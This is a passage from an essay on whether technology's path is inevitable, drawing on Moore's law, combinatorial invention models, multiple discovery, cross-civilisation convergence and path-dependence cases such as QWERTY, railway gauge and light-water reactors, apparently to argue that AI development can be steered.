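- In 1994 the companies planned on three years between generations. Competition pushed them to about two in the late 1990s, and they moved the roadmap's dates forward. The laws of physics were the same before and after, so the pace depended at least partly on how hard companies tried.
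- In 2001 the industry projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. They stuck at around 3 or 4, because engineers could no longer reduce the voltage without transistors leaking too much current. The whole industry expected faster processors and invested accordingly, but didn't get them.

The last episode is evidence against a strong version of MacKenzie's claim, because shared belief can't keep a trend going past a physical limit. The second is evidence against reading Moore's law as a fact of nature. We can't rerun the industry without its roadmap, so we can't know how much of the progress came from coordination. The most reasonable reading is that physics made smaller transistors the obvious direction, while expectation and competition strongly influenced the timing. By 2016, when the companies published their last joint roadmap, only a handful of them could afford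 to make the most advanced chips.

This weakens one argument for inevitability. On his website The Technium, Kelly argues that measurable trends hold steady despite attempts to shift them, and cites his work on Moore's law. But the large, organised attempts to influence that trend aimed to keep it going. Nobody with comparable resources tried to slow it, so its steadiness is weak evidence of what would have happened if someone had.

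### How many next steps are there?

Engineers' expectations may keep them on one path, but that matters for steering only if other paths exist. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould asked whether life would evolve the same way if its history could be rewound and run again. In his newsletter essay *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the economist Matt Clancy asks the same about technology, because he wants to know how well policies that try to direct innovation should work. The answer depends on how path-dependent technology is, meaning how much its outcome depends on the order of earlier events, including small ones.

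His case for strong path dependence starts with small-scale versions of Gould's experiment, which suggest that the effect is at least big enough to notice. He then turns to the number of possible combinations. If new technologies combine existing components, n components give n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 possible triples:

| Components | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 |
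| 200 | 19,900 | 1,313,400 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 |

Clancy calculates in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* that 266 components give about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe, if inventors can combine any number of them at once.

That essay also uses a model by the economist Martin Weitzman to show how quickly the number of possible combinations exceeds what anyone can test. If there are 100 ideas at first and 1% of all pairs produce a new one, testing the 4,950 pairs adds 49 ideas. Testing the new pairs that these make possible adds about 61 more, for a total of 210. By the sixth round there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire national income of the United States for 2020 would have paid for only 21 million tests. People therefore have to choose which pairs to test, and different choices lead to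 different technologies.

Clancy argues that people explore this space haphazardly and incompletely. Patents offer some evidence. Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, found that American patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s. That could mean that inventors are staying close to what they know, as Dosi would expect, or that they have already found most of the good connections. In the model in Clancy (2018), *Inventing by combining pre-existing technologies*, inventors use up the best combinations while learning which other components might work together. He tested the model on more than 80 years of patents, treating 13,517 patent categories as components. Those categories can form about 412 billion triples, most of which will probably never be seriously tried. He adds that ideas which get an early lead, often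 by luck, tend to keep it.

He argues for limits first on the grounds that most combinations, such as chicken ice cream, are useless. If only a small part of the space of combinations is useful, the size of the whole space hardly matters. Nature also has the same regularities everywhere, and people can probably discover them by many routes. Inventors have an advantage over biological evolution because they can dismiss most bad combinations without building them. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that sterile combinations never entered an inventor's mind.

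Jones models the quality of each new combination as a random draw, for instance from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. When the best existing technology scores 0, half of all new combinations beat it. When it scores 1, about one in six does, and when it scores 5, fewer than one in three million do. Progress can still continue at a steady rate because the number of combinations grows fast enough to offset the worsening odds, but only if inventors can search them with almost no effort. The economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl assume instead that researchers get worse at searching as the possibilities multiply, and in their model progress slows.

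These models are about the speed of progress, but the same assumption also matters for its direction. Inventors who want the same thing would tend to choose the same technology, wherever they started, if they could survey every option and pick the best, but they can end up with different technologies if they see only options close to their current methods. The history of engineering that Dosi and Nelson describe fits the second case much better, though inventors clearly have foresight that random mutation lacks.

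Clancy also uses biology to suggest that only a small part of a large space of possibilities may be useful. The evidence from proteins is mixed. Arjuna Subramanian, in a thesis at the California Institute of Technology, puts the number of possible chains of 100 amino acids at about 10¹³⁰ and says that there are workable proteins beyond those sampled so far. *Simple mechanisms for the evolution of protein complexity* argues that huge numbers of different sequences can produce the same complex feature, so evolution can reach it from many starting points. But Isakova and colleagues at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) found in simulations that ancestry limits the diversity of proteins far more than anything else, according to OIST's *Identifying the limits of protein evolution*. Proteins have stayed fairly close to their ancestors' sequences. Life may have used a small set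 of proteins because it started near them, and the same could be true of people and their technologies.

Clancy concludes that path dependence is probably quite strong but has limits. He thinks people can probably have a big effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but he suspects that the major paradigms tend to turn up eventually in one form or another. His caution about the paradigms seems right, because nobody has measured what share of possible technologies is useful. Even if his suspicion is correct, he thinks it leaves enormous scope for policy. He agrees with Barnett and colleagues about the broad paradigms but disagrees about the order in which technologies arrive.

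### Narrow in which respects?

Whether people have a real choice between technologies depends on how the ones that work differ. Determinists can easily show that most imaginable technologies don't work, but this doesn't prove that people have no choice. Suppose that 99% of the 161,700 triples fail, leaving 1,617. If all of those are equally dangerous, people who care about safety have nothing to choose between. But they would have a very important choice even if only two designs worked, provided one was much safer than the other.

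A technology can have little room to change in one respect and a lot in another. Airliners fly at about the same speed as they did in the early 1960s, because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound and airlines won't pay for the extra fuel. Over the same period, engineers made airliner engines far quieter. New designs could therefore do much more for people who lived near airports than for passengers who wanted faster flights.

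Barnett and colleagues therefore need to show that the range of workable AI systems is narrow in a specific way, with systems that replace workers beating those that assist them. The failure of most other designs is irrelevant to that claim. They argue that a robot that cleans an empty room is worth more than a vacuum cleaner someone has to push. That argument is about cost and demand, and governments can change both with taxes, subsidies and rules.

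## Convergence: whether separate inventors arrive at the same technologies

If constraints leave engineers only a few workable next steps, people working separately should often take the same one. Convergence happens when separate inventors or societies arrive at the same or equivalent technology. Determinists count it among their best evidence, and they find it both among inventors living at the same time and among civilisations that had no contact with each other.

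### Inventions that several people made

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people independently make the same invention or discovery. The sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. In 1922 they published a list of 148, including the discovery of sunspots, which four men each made in 1611. Allport's *Social Change* (1924) summarised Ogburn's explanation that the existing culture supplies an inventor's materials and concepts, so the achievement of a genius is the inevitable product of the age.

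In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, the sociologist Robert Merton called independent multiple discovery "in principle the dominant pattern" in science and said that discoveries made only once were the ones that needed explaining. He thought lists of multiple discoveries missed most cases, because researchers often drop a project when they hear that someone else has finished it. In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly gives the example of the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who wrote in 1949 that he had abandoned a set of questions after noticing that several others were pursuing them.

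The law professor Mark Lemley makes a similar claim about technology in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*. He reports that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies found that two or more teams invented almost every one at nearly the same time. Lemley credits Edison with finding a bamboo fibre that worked better in a lamp that Sawyer and Man had developed, not with inventing the light bulb. IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011) disputes his facts about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and penicillin.

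Kelly also cites two studies. In 1974 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether anyone had ever anticipated their work. About 46% said this had happened once or twice, and another 16% said three times or more. The economist Adam Jaffe studied patent disputes over near-simultaneous inventions. In 45% of them, both sides could prove they had working models within six months of each other, and in 70% within a year.

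These figures are weaker evidence than they look. A scientist who has written forty papers and been anticipated on one counts toward Hagstrom's 46%, even if nobody anticipated the other thirty-nine. Jaffe looked only at cases where two parties already claimed the same invention, so his figures show how close together rival claims tend to be but not how common they are. Nathan Myhrvold, whose company Intellectual Ventures gathers inventors to think up patentable ideas, told Kelly that other people had also come up with about 20% of its inventions, as far as he knew. Jay Walker, who founded a similar company, guessed that the figure was probably 100% for software tools in a crowded field such as e-commerce. How often inventors arrive at the same idea seems to depend a lot on how many people are looking.

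### How many inventions people miss

The psychologist Dean Simonton combined Ogburn and Thomas's list with several others, which gave him 1,546 cases. He counted how many discoveries had two makers, how many had three, and so on. The counts fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, independent chance of making it happen. If each findable invention receives m discoveries on average in some period, the share that receives exactly k discoveries is:

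P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1.

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had already explained the idea in 1963 with an apple tree. Suppose 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random. Nobody reaches for 368 of the apples, one person reaches for each of another 368, and two or more people reach for each of the remaining 264. If discoveries are spread in the same way, with an average of one per findable invention, people in a given period would make about 26% of the inventions more than once and still miss about 37%.

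Price compared this with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber had examined:

| Number of discoverers | Merton and Barber's cases | Poisson model with 1,000 findable inventions and an average of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 |
| 5 or more | 17 | 4 |

The model fits well except in the last row, where some inventions attracted far more discoverers than it predicts, probably because some problems are much more popular than others. If so, people miss even more inventions than the model implies. Suppose half of the findable inventions receive 0.2 discoveries on average and the other half receive 1.8, which keeps the overall average at 1. People then find 28% of the inventions more than once, about as many as before, but they miss 49% instead of 37%.

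No one can observe the inventions that people missed, so these percentages depend on the model, and the result changes a great deal with the average:

| Average discoveries per findable invention | Missed | Found once | Found more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

This gives determinists a good reply. If Lemley is right that almost all significant technologies have several inventors, the average for those technologies must be high. For 95% of the ones that people invent to have more than one inventor, the average has to be about 4.5, and people would then miss only about 1% of such technologies. Perhaps they miss many minor inventions but hardly any important ones. However, researchers choose technologies for these surveys because the technologies succeeded, so an important one that nobody developed can't appear. Historians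 also look hardest for rival claimants to famous inventions.

The model also covers only a fixed period. If each invention is discovered an average of once in twenty years and people keep searching at the same rate, the average rises to three after sixty years, and only 5% of inventions remain undiscovered. An invention that one generation misses is likely to turn up later if people keep looking for it.

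But governments and funders can influence the search itself. Suppose a government persuades half the researchers in a field to work on something else, and this halves the average. If the average was 1, the share of inventions that anyone finds in the period falls from 63% to 39%. If it was 4.5, the share falls only from 99% to 89%. So it should be much easier to hold back a technology that few people are pursuing than one that many are. Simonton found that multiple discoveries have become more frequent over the centuries and that the gaps between the discoverers have shrunk, which suggests that many fields are getting more crowded.

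### What the inventors had in common

The Poisson model assumes that inventors search independently, but people who have never met can still share training, tools and problems. Barnett and colleagues cite the smelting of aluminium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out, without knowing of the other's work, how to make the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing electricity through it.

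Hall and Héroult knew much of the same chemistry. Hall learned his from Frank Jewett, a professor at Oberlin College who had studied in Germany and met Friedrich Wöhler, a pioneer of aluminium. Jewett told his students that whoever found a cheap way to make the metal would get rich. Héroult had read a book on aluminium by Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, who had made it commercially in the 1850s and had experimented with cryolite and electricity. Both men were ambitious, in their early twenties and working on the same problem, and the dynamo had recently made strong electric currents much cheaper.

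The telephone is a less certain case of independent invention. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had both been trying to send several telegraph messages down one wire using different musical tones, because telegraph companies would pay well for the extra capacity. From there it was a fairly short step to sending speech. Lawyers for both men went to the US patent office on 14 February 1876. Barnett and colleagues report that the office recorded Bell's application as the fifth filing that day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, whereas Kelly says Gray applied three hours before Bell. Both could be true if a clerk was slow to record Gray's papers.

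Gray had filed a caveat, a notice that he was working on an invention. It described a transmitter with a wire dipped in liquid. Bell first transmitted intelligible speech the following month, using a liquid transmitter. Accusations of espionage and bribery followed, and historians still disagree about whether Bell took the idea from Gray.

Multiple discovery is good evidence that a technology didn't depend on one particular person. Without Hall, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, because Héroult independently invented the same process. But both men worked under the same historical conditions, so their example is little evidence of what would have happened under different ones, for example if nobody had yet built a good dynamo. The same caution applies to rival AI laboratories that reach similar results after reading the same papers.

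The conditions that inventors share are also the easiest for governments and funders to change. A government that offers a prize or pays for a new university course influences all potential inventors at once, including those it has never heard of.

### Societies that developed apart

Civilisations that had no contact with each other should provide a better test. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in Mexico in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples irrigated and terraced their fields, built cities on rectangular grids around public squares, used zero, wove and dyed cotton, traded with currency and put up monumental stone buildings. Both had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that societies often have only one efficient way to solve a problem.

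It is hard to explain all the similarities by chance, but there were many differences too. The Spaniards had steel, gunpowder and ocean-going ships, while the Aztecs fought with blades of volcanic glass and grew crops on artificial islands in shallow lakes. Spain also hadn't developed everything on the list of similarities by itself. Zero, for instance, reached it from India through the Arab world. Europe, Asia and North Africa had exchanged ideas for thousands of years, so they are closer to one independent case than to dozens.

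In *Progression of the Inevitable*, an essay on his website, Kelly even claims that people on separate continents developed technologies in the same order. Metalworking and writing are a counterexample. People in the Near East smelted copper more than a thousand years before anyone there could write. In Mesoamerica, which stretches from Mexico into Central America, people wrote for centuries before they worked metal.

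People in the Andes worked metal for thousands of years without developing a written script. The Incas ran a large empire with khipus, knotted cords that recorded numbers and, according to the anthropology magazine SAPIENS, narratives. Perhaps any large empire needs a way to keep records, but writing is not the only one that works.

Societies also do not always keep a writing system once they have one. According to the Field Museum (2022), the archaeologist Gary Feinman and colleagues found that the Classic Maya and others did not always keep using their elaborate scripts. Feinman thinks Mesoamerican states with more collective government and simpler writing tended to last longer.

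### The wheel in Mesoamerica

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that distant civilisations made independently. Mesoamericans did invent it, as shown by small clay animals that roll on wheels and axles, but as far as anyone knows they never used it for transport. The archaeologist Gordon Ekholm described a group of the animals from Mexico's Gulf coast in 1946. Many of these figures are centuries older than the Aztec empire, and archaeologists aren't sure whether they were toys or ritual objects.

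Poor roads can't be the whole explanation. Drago quotes an account of Maya limestone causeways, many of them ten to twelve feet wide. One ran almost straight for more than sixty miles.

Macmillan's *Trade and Technology*, part of a world history textbook, points to the lack of large animals such as horses and oxen. Drago doesn't think this is enough of an explanation, because people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The llama example only weakly supports his view, since llamas are small, many Inca roads climbed mountainsides by steps, and archaeologists have found no sign that Andean people knew the wheel. No society in the Americas is known to have had both the wheel and an animal to pull a cart, so we can't tell whether one that had both would have built carts.

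His point about wheelbarrows is better, but it may also show that they are hard to think of. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they began using wheelbarrows around 1200. Like the Aztecs, the Romans seem to have overlooked the idea. That is a problem for the claim by Barnett and colleagues that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist.

Another explanation is that working wheels were hard to make. *Why did it take so long*, a Roots of Progress collection of theories about late inventions, includes the argument that the axle is the difficult part. It must fit closely enough not to wobble but loosely enough to turn, and carpenters may have needed metal tools to make one. A clay figure avoids this problem because it carries no load.

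Mesoamericans also had porters, who could carry loads over rough ground, and canoes, which could carry much more by water. Such alternatives can matter even where people already use wheels. People in the Middle East had carts, roads and draught animals, but in the first centuries AD they largely gave up wheeled transport for pack camels, which were cheaper and needed no roads.

These explanations are compatible, and nobody can measure from a single case how much each contributed. Drago argues from the missing carts that either civilisations can choose which technologies to prioritise, or they don't always invent the best one. The case of the camel suggests that the wheel was not always the best technology. A determinist can accept this and say that societies converge only when they face the same conditions. But that is a much weaker claim than saying that all societies follow one fixed course,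 and people can change some of the conditions.

### Whether premodern cases count

*No True Scotland* (Maas, 2026) argues against another possible determinist objection, that such cases are too old to matter. Maas, who studies AI governance and has written on technological restraint, is publishing a series of essays on technological contingency, meaning how far technology could have turned out differently. He collects cases in which premodern societies took surprising paths. Cahokia, for example, became a complex and powerful society in North America without writing, and Pacific islanders navigated using charts made from sticks. Maas concludes that the workable options are limited but more numerous than people tend to assume.

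His series answers several objections: that the differences concern only frivolous technologies, that local materials and needs explain them completely, and that the unusual paths were obviously dead ends. In *No True Scotland* he turns to the reply that these societies were not real technological civilisations. He considers five ways to define one and rejects them all:

- **Familiar features such as stone monuments, roads and armies.** This makes the argument circular, because societies chosen for having these things will of course all have them. It also overlooks people without obvious rulers who organised huge projects. Silbury Hill, a mound that Neolithic farmers built in England, is comparable in volume to the pyramids of Giza.
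- **Lasting works of art.** This favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan empire put up wooden towers at least 400 feet tall near modern Peshawar, but lightning eventually burned them down.
- **The welfare of the population.** Many oppressive states developed important technologies.
- **Resilience.** Some Bronze Age states fell to invaders who lacked their technology, and people outside states sometimes outlasted the empires next to them.
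- **A contribution to the Industrial Revolution.** Historians disagree about its causes. If coal was decisive, only earlier choices about mining matter. If the exchange of ideas was decisive, the ancestors of the printing press matter instead.

Maas accepts that recent societies more like our own probably teach us more, but he wants people to judge each case on its merits instead of excluding whole periods in advance. That seems reasonable. Barnett and colleagues use the Aztec street grid as evidence themselves, so they can hardly dismiss the Aztecs' lack of carts as irrelevant.

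The determinist's best reply is that industrial capitalism narrows the options in a way earlier economies did not. Heilbroner took this view in a later essay, describing capitalism as an "economic force field" that gives technical change a more regular path than it had in ancient China or Rome. Firms that choose an expensive method lose customers to firms that don't, and modern economies employ far more inventors, who are less likely to miss a good idea. The historian Peter Perdue answered that agrarian societies were not static either. Maas adds that slow change can make it easier to see what a single invention did, because the next one takes longer to arrive.

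Heilbroner's argument is plausible, but convergence can't confirm it. Modern countries trade and copy each other's machines, so their similar cars don't show that they would have arrived at them separately. The evidence has to come from how competition works. Competition also pushes firms towards whatever their customers will pay for, which is why navigation systems for missiles and airliners improved in different ways.

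### Which choices convergence leaves open

Convergence is stronger evidence about whether a capability will appear than about when. Drago notes that the ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody made anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. A delay that long would matter a great deal to the people who lived during it.

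How much convergence people find in design depends on how closely they look. Barnett and colleagues point out that vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, separately evolved eyes with a lens, an iris and a retina. But nerve fibres run across the front of the vertebrate retina and pass through it, leaving a blind spot, which octopuses don't have. Flies see well enough to survive with a completely different kind of eye.

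Kelly cites historians who found 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison, whose designs used many kinds of filaments, wires and bases. He considers the electric bulb inevitable, but not any particular version of it. The version still affected how much it cost to light a city. Edison used a filament with high electrical resistance. A lamp with a hundred times the resistance needs a tenth of the current for the same power, so a given supply wire wastes a hundredth as much energy. This allowed Edison to light a district of New York without spending a lot on thick copper cables.

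In the race to use nuclear energy during the Second World War, several teams developed the same capability but used it differently. The physicist and historian Spencer Weart found that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States had each worked out the four-factor formula, which helps to determine whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. Wartime secrecy kept most of them apart, though they had all read the same physics before the war. Kelly takes this as strong evidence that the formula was inevitable by then. But the teams made different assumptions and emphasised different factors. Four treated the formula as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two went on to build the bomb.

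## Path dependence: how early choices become hard to reverse

The third premise of the determinist argument is that adopted technologies become entrenched. Economists explain this with path dependence. Their models and cases support the premise fairly well, at least for some technologies, but count against the conclusion determinists draw from it.

### What path dependence means

In a path-dependent process, the order of earlier events, even small ones, affects the outcome. Having causes in the past isn't enough, since everything has them. The temperature of a bath, for example, depends on how much hot and cold water someone ran into it, but hardly at all on which tap they opened first.

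In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) gives an example in which small early events matter. Cars arrive on an island where drivers don't care which side of the road they use. At first some drive on the left and some on the right. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else joins it. Nobody could predict the winning side from the drivers' preferences, and an event as small as a dog running into the road in the first week might decide it.

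Path dependence also differs from sunk cost, which is money someone has spent and can't get back. A factory owner may keep an outdated machine because it is paid for, but only until it wears out. Puffert's *Path Dependence* contrasts this with railway gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, although most engineers have preferred a wider one. George Stephenson had worked with that gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became a model for railways elsewhere. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches.

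None of the equipment from those early railways is still in use. The gauge has lasted because track and wheels wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is already there.

Convergence, where different histories lead to the same result, is the opposite of path dependence. Railways are an example of both. Countries all over the world built them, but Spain still has a wider gauge than France because of what its early builders chose.

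Lock-in is a state in which no single actor finds it worthwhile to leave an adopted technology. A Spanish train company that changed the spacing of its wheels on its own would have very little track to run on. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* explains that keeping the old technology can be what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by leaving alone, even if everyone would be better off leaving together. A coordinated switch can therefore sometimes end lock-in. In 1967 the Swedish government moved the whole country's traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single morning.

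### Why popular technologies become more attractive

Lock-in often comes from increasing returns to adoption, which means that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This happens for several reasons. Manufacturers learn from experience, which is one explanation for the experience curve. Larger scale can also lower costs, as when a railway spreads the cost of its track over more freight. Some technologies, such as the telephone, connect their users and so become more useful as more people get them. Other companies make equipment and services that work with the popular technology. And people who expect a technology to win choose it to avoid getting stuck with the loser, which helps it win.

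The contest between two video recorders, Sony's Betamax and JVC's VHS, involved several of these. Puffert draws on a study by Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that VHS took an early lead because JVC shared the design with several large competitors, those companies quickly built a lot of manufacturing capacity, and VHS tapes played for longer. Early Betamax tapes couldn't hold a full game of American football. Manufacturers and shops then backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so. Film rental shops came later and stocked more titles for the more popular machine, which drove Betamax out of the market.

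The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think VHS won simply because customers wanted longer tapes. If they are right, VHS would probably have won even if it had started behind, and the contest wasn't path-dependent. The evidence of bandwagon behaviour suggests the early lead mattered too, but we can't tell how much from one contest.

Not every technology has increasing returns. Arthur points out that hydroelectric power gets more expensive as people use up the best dam sites. Electricity companies then turn to other sources, and several technologies share the market in a fairly predictable way. So the premise that early choices become entrenched is much stronger for railways and telephones than for power stations in general.

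### A model of two competing technologies

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the standard model of how early choices become hard to reverse. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer chooses once, on arrival, and considers only what the technologies offer at that moment.

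Suppose each buyer gains 10 from their favourite and 6 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier buyer of the technology they choose. If n(A) people have already bought A and n(B) have bought B, someone who prefers B gains:

- from A: 6 + 0.5 × n(A)
- from B: 10 + 0.5 × n(B)

They choose A if 0.5 × (n(A) − n(B)) is greater than 4, which means A leads by more than 8. For example, if 12 people have bought A and 3 have bought B, the next person who prefers B gains 12 from A and only 11.5 from B. They buy A, which increases its lead and gives the next person who prefers B even more reason to buy it. From then on, everyone buys A. Likewise, everyone buys B once it leads by more than 8.

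With an endless supply of buyers, one of the technologies is certain to get that far ahead. While the contest is open, the lead goes up or down by one at random with each buyer. A run of 17 buyers with the same preference would end the contest from any position. Each new group of 17 buyers has the same small chance of being such a run, so the chance that one never happens falls to zero as the number of buyers grows. The contest usually ends long before such a run occurs. If buyers who are exactly torn stick with their favourite, it takes 81 buyers on average, and about 99% of contests are over within 300.

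The winner is a matter of chance. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* relates the calculation to "gambler's ruin", an old problem about two players who bet until one has lost everything. Each technology starts with a 50% chance, and the odds shift with the lead:

| Lead | Chance that the leader wins | Subsidy needed to win over someone who prefers the other technology |
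|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None |
| 3 | 67% | None |
| 6 | 83% | None |
| 10 | 100% | More than 1 |
| 20 | 100% | More than 6 |
| 40 | 100% | More than 16 |

The last column comes from the two formulas. When the leader is ahead by L, someone who prefers the other technology loses 0.5 × L − 4 by choosing it, so a subsidy has to be larger than that to change their choice. Once the market has locked in, a smaller subsidy has no effect.

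On average, even the subsidies in the table would only stop the lead from growing, because people who prefer the leader would still buy it. To reduce the lead, a government has to win over those buyers too, and they each need a subsidy 8 higher. Paying every buyer enough to bring the lead down to 8 costs about 87 on average from a lead of 20, and about 392 from a lead of 40. Even at a lead of 8, the subsidized technology has only a one in 18 chance of winning unless the subsidies continue.

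The same government could have acted at the start by getting the first three buyers to choose its preferred technology. This would have cost only about 5 on average, because half of them would have chosen it anyway, and would have raised the technology's chance of winning from 50% to 67%. Arthur recommends that a government with a clear favourite should help it from the start. He also warns that a large enough subsidy later on can drive out the dominant technology, so a government that wants to keep both in use will find it very hard to strike the right balance.

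These results depend on the assumptions. If the gains from adoption run out at some point, the two technologies can end up sharing the market. A small market may also run out of buyers before either technology gets far enough ahead to dominate. Expectations usually make dominance by one technology more likely, because people who can guess which one will win may adopt it sooner.

### The QWERTY keyboard

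The QWERTY keyboard, named after its first six letters, is the most famous example of lock-in and also the most disputed. In the 1870s Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter so that the metal arms striking the paper would jam less often, and Remington began to mass-produce the machine. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that this layout beat its rivals largely by coincidence.

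On his account, typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines they could find trained typists for, and students learned the keyboard that offices used. Manufacturers soon abandoned the design that jammed, but they kept the keyboard. August Dvorak introduced a rival layout in the 1930s, and very few people adopted it, although experiments seemed to show it was much faster.

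Liebowitz and Margolis published a long attack on this story in 1990, and wrote in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) that the evidence "has been cooked". Their economic objection is that Dvorak's keyboard was never much better. David had cited a wartime US Navy experiment that found large gains, but Liebowitz and Margolis discovered that Dvorak had been the Navy's leading expert on that kind of study. In a government experiment in 1956, typists switching to Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. Other studies estimated the layout's advantage at between 2% and 6%, though the ergonomics expert Donald Norman told Puffert that it was nearer 10%.

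Suppose that retraining takes 100 hours and then saves 5% of a person's typing time. They would have to type for 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, to recover those 100 hours. Someone who types for an hour a day would need more than five years. Most people therefore have little reason to switch, and Liebowitz and Margolis seem right that keeping QWERTY isn't a market failure. Computer users can also change the layout in the settings for free, but few do. They now stay with QWERTY mostly because they have already learned it, rather than because they depend on other users.

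The historical objection is weaker. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that typists using other keyboards won some early speed contests, and that manufacturers competed fiercely. They inferred that QWERTY must have been at least as good as its rivals, and that a manufacturer with a better keyboard could have trained typists itself. But Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that manufacturers trained typists while QWERTY was becoming dominant, and that they didn't address David's argument about typing schools.

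A later study, *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013), challenges the idea that the QWERTY layout was an accident. Kay examined the keyboard and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY and the German QWERTZ, and found that each was a highly efficient adaptation to its users' needs and to the technical problems of its setting.

If Kay is right, QWERTY might have won again under the same conditions, so its victory was less path-dependent than David thought. It would still be an example of lock-in, because people kept it after the mechanical problem had gone, but a determinist can accept that kind of lock-in. Path dependence undermines inevitability only if the early choice could have gone another way, and QWERTY is poor evidence of that. Railway gauge is much better evidence, because engineers disagreed about the best width and railways of several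 widths worked.

### Whether an inferior technology can win

In the basic model, neither technology is better for everyone, but Puffert describes a variation in which one is. Technology A gives its first buyer a payoff of 10, which rises by 1 for every ten earlier buyers. Technology B starts at only 4 but rises by 3 for every ten. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A slightly better for the second, and later buyers keep choosing it for the same reason. After 90 purchases, A gives the next buyer 19, whereas B would have given 31 if all the earlier buyers had chosen it. This happens even though each buyer took the better option available at the time.

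Liebowitz and Margolis replied that someone who owned B and could foresee its future would sell it cheaply at first and charge more later. In this example, discounts totaling about 63, spread over the first 20 buyers, would be enough to get B started. This is a good answer for products backed by companies, such as video recorders, but it doesn't work for a technology that nobody owns, such as a railway gauge, or when nobody knows which option will improve more. It also doesn't support determinism, because a company that uses early discounts to change which technology wins is steering the technology.

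In 1995 Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence:

1. In first-degree path dependence, history affects the outcome, but the outcome is no less efficient than the alternatives.
2. In second-degree path dependence, people regret the outcome with hindsight, but they couldn't have known better, or changing it would cost more than it's worth.
3. In third-degree path dependence, people could have had a better outcome at a worthwhile cost and still didn't get it.

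They think that only the third degree would be a market failure, and that nobody has found a real example of it. David replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than its critics presume, and usually quite different.

Puffert's best candidate for third-degree path dependence is the very small coal wagon that Britain's railways used until the middle of the twentieth century. The historian Peter Scott estimated that larger, modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But the collieries and other private owners had the right to run the small wagons, and a railway would have saved little until most of those wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal mines and the railways. Whether this counts as third-degree depends on what it would have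 cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which Scott didn't estimate.

Even first-degree path dependence matters for steering, though. The three degrees are defined by efficiency, and two technologies can be equally efficient for the people who buy them but differ greatly in their effects on everyone else, for instance in how dangerous they are.

### The light-water reactor

Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries away the heat and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use gas or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, in the first years of civilian nuclear power gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate.

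The economist Robin Cowan described in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) how a submarine reactor design came to be used in a civilian power station. In the late 1940s the US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and Captain Hyman Rickover, who ran the programme, backed one cooled by pressurised water. The first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. The American government also wanted to show the world a peaceful use of nuclear energy as soon as possible, and the Navy's design was the most developed. Rickover's team adapted it for a power station at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, which opened in 1957.

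Engineers then learned more about light-water reactors than about any other kind, which made light-water reactors the sensible choice for later stations too. The effect lasted for decades. The *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that American utility executives later asked for safer and simpler new reactors, but rejected any radical departure from proven technology and strongly favoured staying with light water.

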